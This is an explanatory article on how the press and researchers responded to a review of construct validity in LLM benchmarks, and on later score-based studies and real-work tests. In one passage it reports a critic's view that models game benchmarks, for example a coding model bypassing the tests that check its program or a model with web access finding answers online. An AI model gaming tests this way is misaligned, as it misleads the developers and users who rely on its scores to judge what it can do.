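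The advice is not new either. In their opinion article, Bean and colleagues quote an academic who reviewed their study and called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That is fair, but only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so knowing about these practices was clearly not enough to make researchers follow them. Bean and colleagues want conference reviewers to ask for uncertainty estimates with every new benchmark.

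Few benchmark papers from 2026, if any, seem to include the completed checklist proposed in the review. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026), a thesis project at the IT University of Copenhagen, does follow some of the review's recommendations, which it cites. Its benchmark tests whether a search system can find a legal passage whose relevance depends on another passage it refers to. Jalocha and Michelsen define this narrow ability precisely and filter out questions that a system can answer without the second passage. In a random sample they checked by hand, about 80% of the questions worked as intended. The thesis also has a section on construct validity, but its appendices do not include the completed checklist.

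## How did the press and other researchers respond?

### Press coverage

The Guardian, NBC News, The Register, Gizmodo and several technology sites covered the review in November 2025. Many of the articles drew on the Oxford Internet Institute's press release. They generally reported the sample size correctly but were less accurate about which tests the sample contained and what the findings imply about AI models.

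Some press coverage gave the impression that the review was mainly about safety tests, but alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 papers, and reasoning benchmarks were more than twice as common. Robert Booth of the Guardian presented the benchmarks as a safety net for new AI systems. Quinn, in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, wrote of "over 440 AI safety benchmarks", and the Tom's Guide headline was *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds*. Some benchmarks in other categories may also bear on safety, and Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for their contested definitions. But the review's overall percentages mostly describe other kinds of test, so they are weak evidence about safety tests in particular.

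Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described the sample as "hundreds of the most widely used tests", but Bean and colleagues chose papers by keyword and conference, whether or not anyone still used the benchmark. Computing also reported that the flaws mean scores "may be irrelevant or even misleading". In the review, those words apply to high scores on a benchmark with low construct validity. The reviewers recorded weaknesses that could lower validity but did not establish how valid each benchmark was.

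The claim that about half of the benchmarks lack a clear definition came from Oxford's press release, and Bean and colleagues repeat it in their opinion article for Transformer, an AI news site. Only about 22% of the papers give no definition at all, so the claim must also count many contested definitions as unclear. But researchers may contest a definition that is clear, such as one that states exactly what counts as harmless.

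The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*, adds that these benchmarks do not explain how to measure the ideas either. That cannot be right, because every paper in the sample had to introduce a working test and report models' results on it.

Jared Perlo of NBC News reported that evaluation methods "routinely oversell" AI performance, and Gizmodo described models as "dumber than you think" in *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*. The review did not measure whether benchmarks overstate performance. Bean and colleagues ran no models, and their reviewers judged the claims in 435 papers to be consistent with the definition used and those in 18 to be inconsistent. Contamination raises scores, but a strict answer format can make a model look worse than it is, an example the press release itself gives. To find out whether benchmarks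 oversell models overall, researchers would have to compare scores with performance on real tasks.

Gizmodo used GSM8K as its main example and quoted Mahdi's point to NBC that a child who can add two and five has not necessarily mastered mathematical reasoning. This fairly describes the review's concern, but leaves out the verdict that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school maths.

Bean and colleagues also made strong claims, writing on the website of Rocher's research group that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The weaknesses the review found are good reasons to doubt many benchmarks, but they do not prove that most benchmarks fail.

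### First reactions from researchers

Nikola Jurkovic of METR welcomed the checklist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that a system can score highly without meeting a benchmark's real goal.

In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, a December 2025 blog post, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter cites the review as one of many complaints about faulty benchmarks. He then describes what he considers a deeper problem, which is that models can solve benchmarks in ways that do not predict how useful they will be. Machine learning systems are optimized to raise their scores, whether or not a person would consider the method cheating. A coding model may bypass the tests that are supposed to check its program. A model with web access may find the answers online, so writing new questions after its training ended no longer guarantees a fair test.

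Reiter also blames incentives. Academics want to show good results, and companies use benchmarks as marketing and lose little when researchers question the scores. He therefore doubts that better methods will catch on. He wants researchers to measure how models affect actual users, for example by testing whether programmers become more productive.

The checklist addresses only part of this criticism. A benchmark's author can check for contamination and study how models reach their answers, but cannot control how a company runs the test or advertises the result. But Reiter's alternative is hard to apply widely. By his own account, such experiments are very rare, and a trial with programmers would provide little evidence of how the same model affects doctors.

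### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Later researchers have mostly cited the review as evidence of a validity problem, without re-examining its figures. Some have also analysed models' scores.

The broadest of these studies is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which Meera Desai and colleagues posted in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers set out to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly (convergent validity) and those in different groups less similarly (discriminant validity). They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because formatting problems had distorted the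 rankings.

The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but reasoning tests often agreed as closely with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. Among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, two tests with the same label often had a correlation near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the tests were badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

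They also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-back answers in two ways, first using a single ability score for each model across both tests, then using a separate score for each test. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer is ranked above an incorrect one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If separate scores barely improve the AUC, one ability explains both tests about as well as two.

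| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. The gain in the last row shows that the method can separate some labels, but the gain may not reflect two distinct traits. A very cautious model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, and the single-score version cannot represent this inverse relationship. A single trait, caution, could therefore produce the same gain.

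Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method mattered. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings more strongly (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model judged the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

Their most practical finding concerns BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies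 often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

Scores on another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, tracked knowledge more closely than bias. The model uses details such as age, race and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it loses points for gaps between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may show larger gaps and so score worse.

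Researchers at the non-profit institute Ai2 reached the same conclusion about BBQ with different methods. For *BenchMIRT*, also from September 2026, they analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. They gave the statistical program no benchmark labels, but it still produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared when the team repeated the analysis.

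BBQ aligned much more closely with reasoning than with safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Models that reasoned better scored lower on it, because it counts refusing or not knowing as the desired response. A single benchmark can also mix the two signals. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts mainly tracked safety, while the harmless ones, which test for over-refusal, mainly tracked reasoning.

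Ai2 thinks that a single score on these benchmarks can combine several things, but not that the benchmarks are necessarily flawed. With BBQ, a company could improve its model's reasoning and appear to have reduced the model's bias. BBQ is a strong case, since an earlier analysis of other data had already linked it to reasoning, which is why Desai and colleagues tested it.

Ai2 found a clear safety dimension, while Desai and colleagues found weak correlations among safety tests. The choice of tests could explain this apparent conflict. Ai2 used its own safety suite, which includes several tests of harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards. Desai and colleagues covered seven safety concepts.

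### Should researchers start from scores or from theory?

In February 2026, Ryan Kearns, the review's second author, posted a master's thesis supervised by Mahdi, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark made up mainly of reasoning problems.

Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. Applied to these models, the standard method produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, and Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size. The thesis therefore builds size into the model:

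capability = w × log(number of parameters) + ε

Here w is how strongly size affects a given capability, and ε covers everything else that makes one model better or worse at it. An S-shaped curve then links capabilities to scores, levelling off at the score for random guessing and at 100%.

This model produced three large factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, the second includes logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third involves keeping track of changes over several steps. Kearns attributes the change to the explicit treatment of size, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the change. Adding size did improve two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

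Kearns also left out each task in turn and used the estimated capabilities to predict the top fifth of scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap came from a single task.

Timo Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes starting from theory. A nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's idea, is a map of how an ability should relate to other abilities and to things people can observe. Researchers would first write down the relationships they expect, which might be that reasoning rises with working memory but is independent of emotional intelligence. They would then build tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, combine the results into a reasoning score,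 and check whether scores across many models show the expected correlations. If models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a test or the theory would need revision.

Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of how human abilities are related, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the word means what it means for a person, and the test should respect that meaning. Kearns considers this approach misguided because human categories could misrepresent models. Unlike with people, parameter count can help predict a model's abilities, and models learn from huge datasets that may contain the test.

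Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. When data and theory conflict, though, he would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is sensible while many benchmarks are poor, but it also protects the human theory from contrary evidence. For example, the overlap between reasoning and knowledge tests could mean that the tests are bad, or that these abilities are not separate in language models. Correlations alone cannot show which explanation is right, particularly because under the human theory, abilities also correlate through a general factor.

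Freiesleben cites the review as empirical evidence that many benchmarks measure abilities unrelated to their target. This goes further than the review. For instance, Bean and colleagues note that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured answer format, but they did not measure how much such requirements change the scores.

### The defence of benchmarks

Few of these critics want to give up benchmarks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap*, which covers 373 studies, repeats the review's figure for statistical testing but concludes that scores "remain useful evidence" if readers account for problems such as contamination. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports Stanford researchers' estimate that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws. This is compatible with the review's finding that nearly every paper has a weakness, because the review counts even a single missed practice as a weakness.

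Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of Desai's co-authors, distinguishes between using benchmarks to guide progress and using them to certify that a system is ready. An imperfect test can still help a developer choose between two training methods if it tends to favour the better one. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how the model performs with that hospital's staff and patients.

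Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher who has written a book on benchmarks, defends them mainly as a way to rank models. Exact scores often change when researchers write new questions, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. The later studies give this view some support for capabilities. Across Kearns's 19 tasks, the rank correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64, but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. The defence is much weaker for safety. If two bias tests rank models in unrelated orders, a company can choose the test on which its own model does well.

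### Tests based on real work

In their Transformer article, Bean and colleagues wrote that benchmark scores keep improving while real-world applications are "much less effective". The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests this more directly. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The early result was accurate for the agents of 2025 but was outdated within about a year.

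Realistic tests can also separate models that look equal on ordinary benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared two models that roughly tie on its benchmark index. It gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and neither model fully met the standard on any task. All the tasks came from one research group, so the gap could be smaller or reversed in another workplace.
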